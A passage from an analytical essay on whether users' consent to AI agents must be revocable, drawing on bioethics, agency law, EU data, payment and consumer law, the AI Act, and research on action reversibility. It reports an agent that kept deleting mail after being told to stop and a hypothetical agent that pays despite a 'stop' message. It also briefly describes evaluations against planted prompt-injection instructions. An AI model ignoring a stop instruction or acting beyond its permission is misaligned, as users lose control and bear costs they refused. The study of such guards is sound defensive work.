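The case for the right to withdraw is stronger in some studies than in others, because the reasons behind it vary in strength. Schaefer and Wertheimer describe a trial in which treatment has ended and subjects only have to fill in three questionnaires over a year. Hardly any of the five reasons applies there, and Schaefer and Wertheimer leave open whether subjects could agree to a penalty for not finishing. Capell and Wynia (2021), in *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?*, defend mandatory passive follow-up, provided that the consent process discloses it in advance.

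In applying this debate to AI agents, we can separate the user's power to stop from the cost of stopping. A user who halts a booking might fairly owe the airline a cancellation fee or the provider a charge for work done. Even Chwang's example doesn't show that anyone should build an agent that ignores its user, because a fee would usually secure what the other side needs. But a large enough fee could make the power to stop worthless in practice.

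Withdrawal may also come too late to affect everything already done with the person's consent. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) discusses cell lines that laboratories can multiply indefinitely and share worldwide. A donor who changes their mind has much the same problem as a user whose agent has already sent a document to fifty people.

### Binding oneself in advance

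Homer's Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. A Ulysses contract, named after him, asks others to disregard a later change of mind. In psychiatry, these contracts are called self-binding directives. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a patient consents in advance to involuntary treatment in a future crisis and can't revoke that consent during that crisis. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

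Many patients want this option. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analyzed the written answers of 565 people with the condition. Of these, 463 (82%) endorsed self-binding directives, and 411 of those endorsing them said that illness distorts their thinking. Among the 65 who rejected them, 26 insisted that their thinking when unwell was still valid. Only about 6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, so the percentages may not hold for patients in general. But the answers show that some people regard consent they can't withdraw as a way of controlling their own lives.

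The justification for holding people to an earlier decision is weaker if they are thinking clearly when they change their minds. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects Ulysses contracts for people who receive animal organs, because nobody expects those patients to go through a period of impaired judgment. *Consent in flux* similarly argues that if people agree beforehand to have a brain implant removed, but want to keep it after living with it, they have learned something, and the earlier agreement shouldn't automatically override their new preference.

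Intuitions differ even about calm changes of mind. Dougherty discusses a variant of the Odysseus story in which "Subtle Sirens" leave him perfectly rational but give him a new desire to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks the sailors would be kidnapping Odysseus if they kept him tied up, but the audience at a philosophy conference voted 27 to 10 that they could do so.

A user might want to bind an agent in the same way, and some delegations seem valuable because the user can't revoke them. One person might ask an agent to refuse any gambling payment after midnight, however hard they plead. Another might ask it to keep buying shares every month, even if they panic in a crash and tell it to stop. The gambler's agent only has to hold back, so at worst the gambler can't spend their money through it until morning, but the investor's agent has to keep acting against the investor's stated will, with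 money they may by then need for rent.

An agent is poorly equipped to tell panic from a good reason because it mostly has only a line of text to go on, whereas the sailors could see Odysseus and a psychiatrist can examine a patient. A delay would give the investor much of what they want. The agent could stop buying as soon as the investor told it to, but wait two days before acting on an order to sell everything. A passing panic would then do little damage, and the agent would never spend the investor's money over their objection.

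Other irrevocable commitments are useful because someone else can rely on them. A nonrefundable ticket is cheaper, and a seller may prefer a bidder who can't back out. These commitments don't require an agent that nobody can stop. Once the agent submits a binding bid, the bid is past its commit point and the user owes the seller whatever the agent promised, but the user can still stop the agent from bidding on the next lot.

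### Approval after the fact

Jessica was glad that Clayton had pushed her, which raises the question of whether people can consent after the fact. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that they can. He thinks consent is at its core an attitude of not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and people can have that attitude after an event as well as before. For example, a graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper before asking permission, and he didn't mind, though he had no wish to be cited.

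Sun responds with the example of a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, a good judge of what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves the result. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged him.

The difference may be that Chwang had never said no. An agent that guesses its user won't mind a slightly later train is filling a gap in its instructions, as people expect a good assistant to do. An agent that predicts, even correctly, that the user will come to accept something they have ruled out is in the position of Sun's surgeon. A provider also can't treat the absence of complaints as approval. Chwang notes that having no attitude is different from not minding, and a user who never learned that an agent shared their address has no attitude about it.

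### Three standards for valid delegation

The trip in the first section left three standards on the table, and the cases above separate them fairly well.

| Case | Every action must be undoable | The user can halt what remains, and irreversible steps need specific consent | Informed consent at the start is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Nobody could validly agree to an amputation | The patient agrees to this operation in particular and can still refuse on the day | The surgeon may proceed over the patient's objection |
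| Gift | Nobody could give anything away for good | The giver can change their mind until the handover | A giver who has agreed to a gift must hand it over |
| Ulysses contract | Days spent in a hospital make it invalid | It is acceptable only if the patient can no longer decide competently | It binds even a competent patient |

The demand that everything be reversible fails on the first two rows. It is also much stronger than what defenders of revocable consent ask for. Sun would not object if Jessica had jumped willingly, although nobody could have returned her to the ledge in mid-fall. Requiring reversibility would also stop an agent from sending even a private email that the user had read and approved word by word.

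Informed consent at the start works for short tasks with foreseeable effects, such as buying a named book at a stated price, because the user has no time to change their mind and little to learn along the way. With longer tasks, users may not know what they are agreeing to. Someone who asks an agent to move a trip, for example, may not know that it will cancel a nonrefundable ticket. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that users can give informed consent to longer tasks at all, because they can't understand how an agent reaches its decisions. That sets the bar too high, since patients don't follow a surgeon's reasoning either, though they do know which operation they are having.

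The initial permission also becomes a worse guide as agents pass work on. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a proposal for robots that delegate to one another, measures this as "scope creep". If S is the set of actions the person originally authorized, each tied to a place and time, and C is the set that counts as authorized several delegations later, then:

scope creep = 1 − |C ∩ S| / |C|

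If ten actions count as authorized at the end of the chain and the person agreed to only six of them, the score is 0.4. The measure treats all actions alike, so nine file reads the person agreed to and one bank transfer they didn't would score only 0.1. The proposal partly makes up for this by separately rating each physical action for irreversibility. If the rating is above a threshold, as it is for discarding someone's belongings, a human must consent again, whatever the other indicators show.

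The remaining standard, which combines a halt with specific consent, fits the cases best but needs some qualification. The lack of a halt hardly matters when a task takes two seconds and changes nothing important. Specific consent can also be given in advance. A user who writes "cancel the old ticket, I know I'll lose the fare" has consented to that loss, and asking again adds nothing unless the facts have changed. "Sort out my trip" is too vague to count as consent to losing the fare. *Delegation Rights* would require separate confirmation for listed actions, including irreversible transfers, changes to security settings, legally binding submissions and the deletion of important data.

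Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. A traveler could be left without a ticket if the old one is gone and the agent hasn't yet bought the next. In surgery, a patient who withdraws consent halfway still needs someone to close the wound. The equivalent for an agent is to stop, tell the user what is unfinished, and let them choose whether it should tidy up.

### People who never agreed

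A user can waive only their own rights, so the user whose agent took a stranger off the gym's waitlist could not have consented on the stranger's behalf. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* asks whose consent should govern such effects on other people and leaves the question open.

Many effects on other people need no consent from them. If an agent buys the last seat on a flight, another traveler is disappointed but has no complaint. A reasonable test is whether the user would have wronged the person by doing the same thing by hand. By this test, the agent can book the seat without the other traveler's consent, but it would need a stranger's consent to take them off a waitlist. A friend who describes an illness in an email has let the user read about it, but the user would still wrong the friend by copying the details into an insurer's form. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) similarly argues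 that permission for an initial use of personal data does not cover everything an AI system can later produce from it.

*Delegation Rights* calls for extra confirmation of some actions, including messages and transactions that materially affect third parties. This gives the user a chance to notice the problem, but only the user is asked to confirm. When several people have rights in the same thing, such as a shared calendar or a joint bank account, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests group consent and ways for the parties to negotiate. This would be slow, and for a shared calendar most groups would presumably prefer a standing rule about what anyone's agent may change.

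Stopping an agent can also affect other people. Some medical studies deliberately infect healthy volunteers, and *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* warns that volunteers who withdraw after infection may put others at risk. Investigators have tried to plan for this in their study protocols. Stopping an agent raises a similar problem, though the stakes are usually far lower. For example, a user is entitled to stop an agent that is rescheduling a meeting and has told only five of the twelve attendees, but must then tell all twelve when the meeting is.

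## What the law lets a person take back

The law on withdrawal developed long before AI agents existed, through rules about brokers, bank transfers and mailing lists. It usually lets a person stop what hasn't happened yet, but undoing what has already happened is much harder, especially if someone else has relied on it.

### Firing a human agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the US rules. It is a scholarly summary rather than a statute, but American courts often follow it.

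An agent has actual authority while they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to act. The principal can end this authority, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, by telling the agent that it has ended. If a homeowner hires a broker for six months and fires her after two, the broker can no longer act for the homeowner, though the homeowner may owe her damages for breach of contract.

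Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, so a letter that never arrives does not end the agent's authority. Authority can also end without any message, once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, an assistant who is supposed to book flights to a conference should stop if he reads that the organizers have cancelled it.

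A principal who fires an agent may still be bound by the agent's later deals. Apparent authority is an agent's power to bind the principal because a third party reasonably believes, based on something the principal did, that the agent has permission. It can outlast actual authority. Suppose a restaurant's buyer has ordered from the same fishmonger every week for years, and the owner fires the buyer on Monday. A fishmonger who hasn't heard about the firing can hold the restaurant to an order the buyer places on Tuesday. Telling the fishmonger would end the apparent authority. It might also end without notice if the buyer suddenly asked for delivery to a strange address, because the test is whether the fishmonger's belief is still reasonable.

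A principal can't revoke every power. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell pledged shares if the loan goes unpaid. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the borrower can't revoke this "power given as security", and it lasts until the debt is repaid, even if the borrower dies. The power is irrevocable because it exists to protect the lender, whereas an agent who books a trip is supposed to serve the traveler. The provider of an AI agent probably couldn't make the agent's access irrevocable on the ground that it secures the subscription fee, because the power must secure something other than what a principal ordinarily owes an agent.

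### Can software be an agent in law?

Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes a similar position in Europe, where an AI agent has no legal personality and is only a technical means of expressing somebody's will. The company that runs the software could in principle be the user's legal agent, but only if it had agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control.

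Agency law also relies on pressures that don't work on software. The risk of having to pay for the damage discourages a broker from carrying on after her client fires her, but it doesn't deter a program, which has nothing to lose. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for describing the problems of delegation, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or has too much discretion. He doubts that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

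Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that agency law should serve as a specification for software, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and should not be applied to software directly. They look to computer science for ways to meet that specification. One is the application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and can limit what an agent can do. They also want developers to train agents with the duty of loyalty in mind, and want agents to explain themselves so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

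This seems the right way to use the law. If Summer Yue had employed a human to sort her mail, "Do not do that" would have ended their authority to delete anything as soon as they read it. Her AI agent received the same message and kept deleting. Under a legal rule, she would have known who was in the wrong, but she needed the deletions to stop. APIs don't guarantee that either. PocketOS lost its live database because Railway's API accepted a deletion request that the company had never wanted to allow.

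Apparent authority is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent often uses the user's own login, so a shop may have no way of knowing that the user has told the agent to stop. The shop has relied on the order, as the fishmonger did. Rida explains that in most European civil law, an act beyond the representative's powers generally doesn't bind the principal, but apparent authority is an exception there too.

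Rida also describes a possible remedy, a certificate that users could hold in a digital wallet under the EU's updated digital identity rules. It could state, for example, that an agent may spend up to €100 on the user's behalf, and merchants could check it online. If merchants checked it before every purchase, then once a user withdrew the certificate, they would have no reasonable basis for believing that the agent still had permission. Rida warns that such certificates may not become common.

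### Contracts that nobody read

US states dealt with automated contracts well before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review.

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), a proposal for recording what agents agree to, summarizes section 14 as binding the human principal even without their awareness. The section is slightly narrower than that. It provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. Whether the contract binds a particular user depends on whether the program's act counts as the user's own, which section 9 treats as a question of fact. Under the official comments, the program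 is a tool, and the person who employs it is generally responsible for the results. Not having seen the terms is therefore a poor defense. A user who had already told the program to stop has a better one, but the act has no rule for that situation.

Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose someone types 11 when they mean 1, and the seller's automated system gives them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They can avoid the order if they promptly tell the seller, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and haven't benefited from it. The seller can't remove this protection by contract.

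But the act gives much less protection to people who act through an AI agent. The section covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the user's own AI agent orders eleven, no individual has made the error, so the section doesn't seem to apply, and the user has to rely on the general law of mistake. Many online shops also show a review page before payment so the buyer can correct the order, but an AI agent can click through it in a second.

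### Withdrawing consent to the use of data

Data protection law comes closest to making consent valid only if it can be revoked. Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time. The organization must tell them about this right before they consent, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines treat easy withdrawal as necessary for valid consent. In one of their examples, a ticket seller breaks the rule by collecting consent with a click but accepting withdrawals only by telephone during business hours.

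Whatever an organization lawfully did with a person's data before they withdrew consent remains lawful. Consent under the GDPR therefore depends on a way to stop the processing, but not on a way to undo it. The same distinction appears in the better ethical arguments.

A person who withdraws consent can also ask the organization to erase their data under Article 17, provided the organization has no other legal ground for keeping it. Erasure often won't cover copies that an agent has already sent elsewhere. For example, an airline that received a passport number still needs it for the booking and has its own legal grounds for keeping it.

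The right to withdraw consent applies only when consent is the legal ground for using the data, and the GDPR offers five other grounds. A provider whose agent reads a mailbox to do a job the user asked for may rely on its contract with the user instead. The user then has no consent to withdraw under Article 7(3) and may have to end the contract to stop the reading. Article 9, which sets stricter rules for health data, does not include a contract with the user among its grounds, so a provider whose agent handles medical details will often need explicit consent, which the user can withdraw.

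### When a payment becomes final

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, fixes the moment after which a payer can no longer revoke an order. Under Article 80, the moment depends on how the payment starts:

| Kind of payment | Last chance to revoke |
|---|---|
| Bank transfer that the payer orders | Before the payer's bank receives the order |
| Bank transfer scheduled for a later date | The end of the business day before that date |
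| Transfer through a separate payment initiation service | Before the payer consents to the service starting it |
| Card payment through the seller | Before the payer gives the seller consent to the payment |
| Direct debit | The end of the business day before the debit |

After that, the payer can revoke only if the bank agrees. For a direct debit or a payment made through the seller or a payment initiation service, the recipient must agree too. These rules cover only the payment, so a traveler who can't revoke a card payment may still be entitled to a refund from the airline under the terms of the ticket.

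For AI agents, the important distinction is between one payment and a series. Article 64 lets a payer withdraw consent to a series of payments, after which any further payment in the series counts as unauthorized. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. A user who lets an agent buy groceries every week can therefore end the arrangement without disputing past payments.

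The directive has no rule for a user who tells the agent to stop but doesn't tell the bank. It ties consent to the form the payer and the bank agreed on, so a chat message to an AI agent probably doesn't count as withdrawing consent. Until a court or legislator settles the point, the user would be prudent to tell the bank too.

A payer also has eight weeks to ask for a refund of a payment made through the seller if they authorized it without knowing the exact amount and it came to more than they could reasonably have expected. This would help a user whose hotel adds a surprising charge to a card on file, though probably not one whose agent accepted an exact but excessive price at the checkout.

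### Fourteen days to change one's mind

Consumer law goes further than the other models because it lets a person undo a completed purchase without giving a reason. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys something online generally has fourteen days to withdraw. The period starts when goods are delivered or, for services, when the contract is concluded. Withdrawal ends both sides' obligations to perform the contract. The seller must return the money, including the cost of standard delivery, and the consumer must send back the goods. A consumer who asked for a service to start immediately still pays for the part already provided, and one who used the goods more than was necessary to inspect them may owe something for the lost value.

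Since June 19, 2026, businesses that make such contracts through a website or app have had to provide an online withdrawal function. It must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and stay available for the whole withdrawal period. The consumer sends a withdrawal statement and confirms it, and the business acknowledges it with the date and time. This makes it easier to return an agent's bad purchase, and an agent could presumably use the function itself.

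The withdrawal right does not cover many things people would ask an agent to buy, including passenger transport tickets, custom-made goods, and hotel rooms, rental cars and leisure events booked for specific dates. If an agent picks an engraved suitcase over a plain one, the user may lose the right to return it.

An agent might give up the consumer's right to withdraw while shopping. A consumer loses this right for digital content, such as a film, if they expressly consent to immediate delivery and acknowledge that they will lose it. Sellers often collect both with a checkbox. The directive doesn't settle whether an AI agent's tick counts as the consumer's express consent. Requiring agents to ask the consumer before ticking such a box would be sensible.

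### The AI Act's stop button

The EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that the people assigned to oversee them can stop. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these overseers must be able to interrupt a system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details will vary with the system.

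The safe-state requirement matters for tasks like the trip, where stopping the agent at the wrong moment leaves the traveler without a ticket.

The Act gives these powers to overseers, who may not be the people with the most at stake. They work for the deployer, the person or organization that uses the system under its own authority. If a bank uses an AI agent to assess loan applications, the stop button goes to its staff rather than to the applicant. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, such as rescheduling a holiday.

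Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Agents are not a separate category under the Act, as the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains, and they face these requirements only if they qualify as high-risk. One group of high-risk systems consists of certain regulated products and their safety components. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas covered by the other group, in Annex III:

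- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- access to essential services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic practices

Ordinary travel booking, shopping and coding don't appear on the list, but a general-purpose agent might still count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. An agent that its provider advertises for any office task, including sorting job applications, could then need a stop button. Excluding such uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the marketing promoted them. The guidelines are a draft for consultation, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

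Article 14 will also take effect later than originally planned. Kadaboina, like others writing before the Act was amended, gives the original date of August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the article to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for those linked to regulated products, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet oblige anyone to give an agent a stop button. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

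Some agents may struggle to comply even with the extra time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It recommends that providers first list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A provider would need much the same list to work out which actions a user could reverse.

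### A proposed right to delegate

None of these laws invalidates a user's delegation to an AI agent merely because the user can't revoke it. Yukun Zhang and Kemu Xu propose roughly such a rule in *Delegation Rights*. They hold that a delegation is valid only while the account holder continues to authorize it, and that this authorization must be explicit, specific to the task and revocable. The user should know which agent they are authorizing, what data it will see, how long its access lasts, which actions it may take and which of those need separate confirmation.

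Zhang and Xu mainly discuss whether a platform may shut out an agent that a user has authorized. United Airlines, for example, bans bookings by AI agents, and Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent improperly accessed customer accounts. The proposed right would let account holders use an automated agent for anything they may already do by hand. It differs from data portability, the right to move one's data to another service, because the agent works inside the existing account.

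The paper uses an economic model to compare three arrangements. If platforms can exclude any agent, users and developers invest too little in agents, because a platform could shut them out after they have invested. If users can always bring in an agent, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people. Under the third arrangement, which the paper favors, an agent that passes an independent safety standard gets protected access, and a platform can still refuse one that fails.

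In a simulation of online shopping, this reduces the value lost through poor incentives from 20.2% under platform control to 9.6%. Nearly all of the gain comes from extra investment rather than lower risk. Zhang and Xu chose the parameter values to illustrate the mechanism, so the percentages aren't estimates for any real market.

Zhang and Xu define delegation as revocable, so the simulations also don't test whether it must be. They argue that without effective revocation, delegation starts to look like transferring the account to someone else. That is a good reason not to call such an arrangement delegation, but it doesn't prove that the user's consent was invalid, since people can validly give many things away permanently.

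The proposal would be most useful for assigning responsibility. It would make the agent's provider primarily responsible if the agent ignored a revocation or exceeded its authority. The user would be responsible for unlawful instructions and for knowingly overriding warnings. This would help less with open-source agents like Yue's, where it is less obvious who the provider is.

### The trip, with a stop that fails

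Suppose the traveler from the first section types "stop" just after the agent cancels the old ticket. The agent misses the message, pays for the new flight by card and emails the host.

The agent cancelled the old flight before the traveler withdrew, so the only question is whether it had permission to do so. A human agent asked to move a trip back by a week might reasonably believe this included cancelling the old flight, though a careful one would ask before giving up a nonrefundable fare. Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, permission to organize travel options would not automatically cover cancellations. The airline can probably rely on the cancellation either way, because it came from the traveler's own account and looked genuine.

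The agent made the payment after the traveler had told it to stop. A human agent who had read that message would have had no authority to buy the ticket. But the airline did not know about the message, so it has a strong argument that the purchase binds the traveler. The card payment became final when the airline received consent to it, and the bank had no reason to question it. The traveler could argue that the payment was unauthorized, but would have to explain why a message that only the agent received should bind the bank.

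The fourteen-day withdrawal right doesn't cover the flight or the room, but it may cover the traveler's subscription to the AI agent if that is recent enough. In the United States, UETA's rule on errors probably doesn't help, because the traveler made no error in dealing with the airline's system. The best US remedy may be the 24-hour refund, if the new ticket qualifies.

No withdrawal right lets the traveler recall the email. If the email gave a medical reason for the change, the traveler can ask the host to delete it, and can withdraw any consent that allows the agent's provider to handle health data.

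The traveler's strongest remaining claim may be against the company that runs the agent, for continuing after it received an instruction to stop. To bring that claim, the traveler would need to show when the instruction arrived and when the agent paid, so they should save the agent's log before closing the account.

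## Which actions can be undone, and how undo works

The traveler whose agent missed the word "stop" had few legal ways to reverse what it had done, and most of them depended on an airline or a bank. Software can sometimes reverse an action more easily. For example, it can restore an overwritten file in a second if somebody saved the old version and nobody has changed the file since. After a booking or a message, it can usually only compensate for the effects.

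### A reversible action, formally

Research on automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, has an exact definition of a reversible action. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, state it for STRIPS, a simple language for describing planning problems. In STRIPS, a state s is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action a has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, a set of facts it makes true, add(a), and a set it makes false, del(a). The state after the action is the old state minus the deleted facts plus the added ones:

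a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The action is reversible over a set of states S if there is a sequence of further actions, π, that leads back to the start from every state in S where a is possible:

π[a[s]] = s

The sequence π is the reverse plan. Strictly, this is "uniform" reversibility, because one plan has to work for every state in S.

A lamp shows why the choice of S matters. Suppose "switch off" is possible only when the lamp is on, while "switch on" is always possible. Switching on always reverses switching off. But if someone switches on a lamp that was already on, switching it off afterwards leaves the room dark when it was lit before. The reverse plan works only if the lamp was off to begin with, or if somebody recorded its earlier state. Likewise, if an agent makes a shared folder public, making it private is a correct undo only if it was private before.

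Reversibility matters in planning partly because an irreversible action can lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached. It is hard in general to tell whether an action is reversible. Even if the reverse plan has to be fairly short, deciding whether one plan works from all possible states is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Limiting the question to states that fit some description makes it even harder. Most of the agent systems below avoid the general problem by having people label each tool in advance.

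The formal definition also covers only the facts in the model. If the model includes "the message is in the host's mailbox" but not "the host knows why the trip moved", deleting the message counts as a perfect reversal. The definition also doesn't specify who can carry out the reverse plan. The first section's requirements for exact restoration fill both gaps by covering who can write the old state back and what outsiders have seen.

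### Rolling back the agent is easier than rolling back the world

Software can always roll back an agent's context but, as the first section noted, can only partly roll back the world. How much of the world it can recover depends on the actions the agent took, which Zhai and colleagues divide into four classes:

| Class | What defines it | Example | What a change of mind costs |
|---|---|---|---|
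| Idempotent | It leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file | Nothing |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file | The cost of the inverse, usually small |
| Compensable | It has no exact inverse, but a second action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket that the traveler can cancel for a fee | Something, whatever the agent does next |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data without a backup | The user can't have everything they now want |

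The paper concludes that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". For example, a more capable model still can't unsend an email. The proof mostly restates the definitions of the classes, but the conclusion has practical consequences. If the limit comes from the tools, builders can loosen it only by changing the tools or the order of the steps, for example by adding a cancellation function to a booking service.

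Zhai and colleagues' measure of how adaptable a task is, the reversibility ratio, is less convincing. It is the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, so an agent with nine tools for reading and one for paying scores 0.9 even if it makes a payment on every run. They also claim that in a run of n steps, the expected number of actions with unavoidable costs is at least n times one minus this ratio. That would follow only if tools that are neither idempotent nor reversible made up at least as large a share of the agent's calls as of its toolbox.

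Undo can be incomplete for agents that keep memories between sessions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of such systems, that deleting a memory often edits only one copy. A fact that the user asked the agent to forget can survive in a summary the agent wrote earlier, and cutting off the current conversation would not remove it.

Zhai and colleagues used their classes of action to design a procedure for users who change their instructions partway through a task. The software looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It keeps everything before that action, reverses or compensates for what it can from that action onward, and replans the rest. They tested the procedure in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, on tasks such as planning an event or arranging travel, and had another model score the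 results from 1 to 5.

The procedure scored 3.07 on average, about the same as undoing everything and starting again (3.17), and well above ignoring the new instruction (1.99). It threw away 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a restart. But it used more computing, at about 137,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run, compared with 117,000 for a restart. In every run, the new instruction contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. The tools were also simulated, so the runs did not test what happens when an airline refuses a refund.

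### Five classes and 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi apply a finer scale to real tools. Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a full record, without help and before outsiders see the change | Act, then notify the user | 31 (5.8%) |
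| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user approved | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: the action discloses information or destroys something for good | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

The class of a call depends on its worst possible effect, and the classifier treats any tool it doesn't recognize as R4. Because the same tool can do both harmless and harmful things, rules can lower the class for particular inputs. These rules are easy to get wrong, because a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can also call a function that changes something.

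Most of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4, so a standard of consent that required every action to be undoable would rule out more than half of them. But these figures count tools in a catalog, and an agent may use some far more often than others.

The labels are also uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The check was not independent, because Sufi made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches.

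The disagreement was greatest over R1, the class that matters most to a user who wants a real undo. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry placed in R1. The review kept one there and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. The two sets of ratings were based on different assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery. A tool's description rarely gives enough information to answer either question. For example, whether an edit to a shared document is restorable depends on who has the document open.

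MCP has its own labels, which mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for 481 tools, and 118 got a different class from the one in the registry. The labels can't express compensation, so a refundable booking looks like either a harmless change or a permanent one. If an agent had to ask for approval from R2 upwards, relying on the labels would let 20 tools run without the approval they need under the registry, and would stop 41 tools that the registry classes below R2. Since the registry is itself a draft, nobody can say which is right more often.

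### What the classes change in recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether classifying actions carefully would let agents interrupt people less. They used 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, all with the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent was doing ordinary work in 1,209 of the runs, and in the other 949 someone had planted malicious instructions in the material it read.

The study compared a simple rule, which asks for approval before any write action, with a guard that uses the five classes. The guard also tracks the session. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4 unless the user has approved the destination.

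| Policy | Requests for approval in ordinary runs | Harmful actions it would have paused, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Five classes with session tracking | 1,904 | 29 |

The classes did not reduce the interruptions. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under the guard, against 118 under the simple rule. The guard improved security only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. Without that, its coverage fell back to 18. The 29 actions also come from only some of the successful attacks. The attackers reached their goal in 47 runs, but in 18 of them Waghmare and Sufi could not tell which action was responsible. A replay can't show how people would have answered nearly two thousand requests, or what the agents would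 have done after a refusal.

### Saving the earlier state

An agent can make some actions restorable by saving the earlier state itself. A careful version of this, which programmers call prior-state capture, has four steps:

1. Before acting, the software saves everything the action will change and confirms that the copy exists.
2. It carries out the action and records the state it left behind.
3. When the user asks for an undo, it compares the current state with the one the agent left.
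4. If the two match, it writes the saved copy back. If they differ, somebody else has made changes since, and it must either separate those from the agent's or leave the decision to a person.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an action counts as restorable on this basis only if the first step, saving a copy, succeeds. When they made the copy unavailable in a test, the action returned to class R4 and the software withheld the edit. Saving a copy of a file also doesn't lower the class of anything else the same call does, such as sending the file to someone.

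Simple undo functions tend to leave out the comparison in step 3. Waghmare and Sufi tested the effect of this omission by having an agent edit a file, sometimes having a second person edit it afterwards, and then trying three ways of undoing the agent's change. One was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
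|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Brings back the original | Brings back the original | Brings back the original |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file as it is | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the other person's |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |
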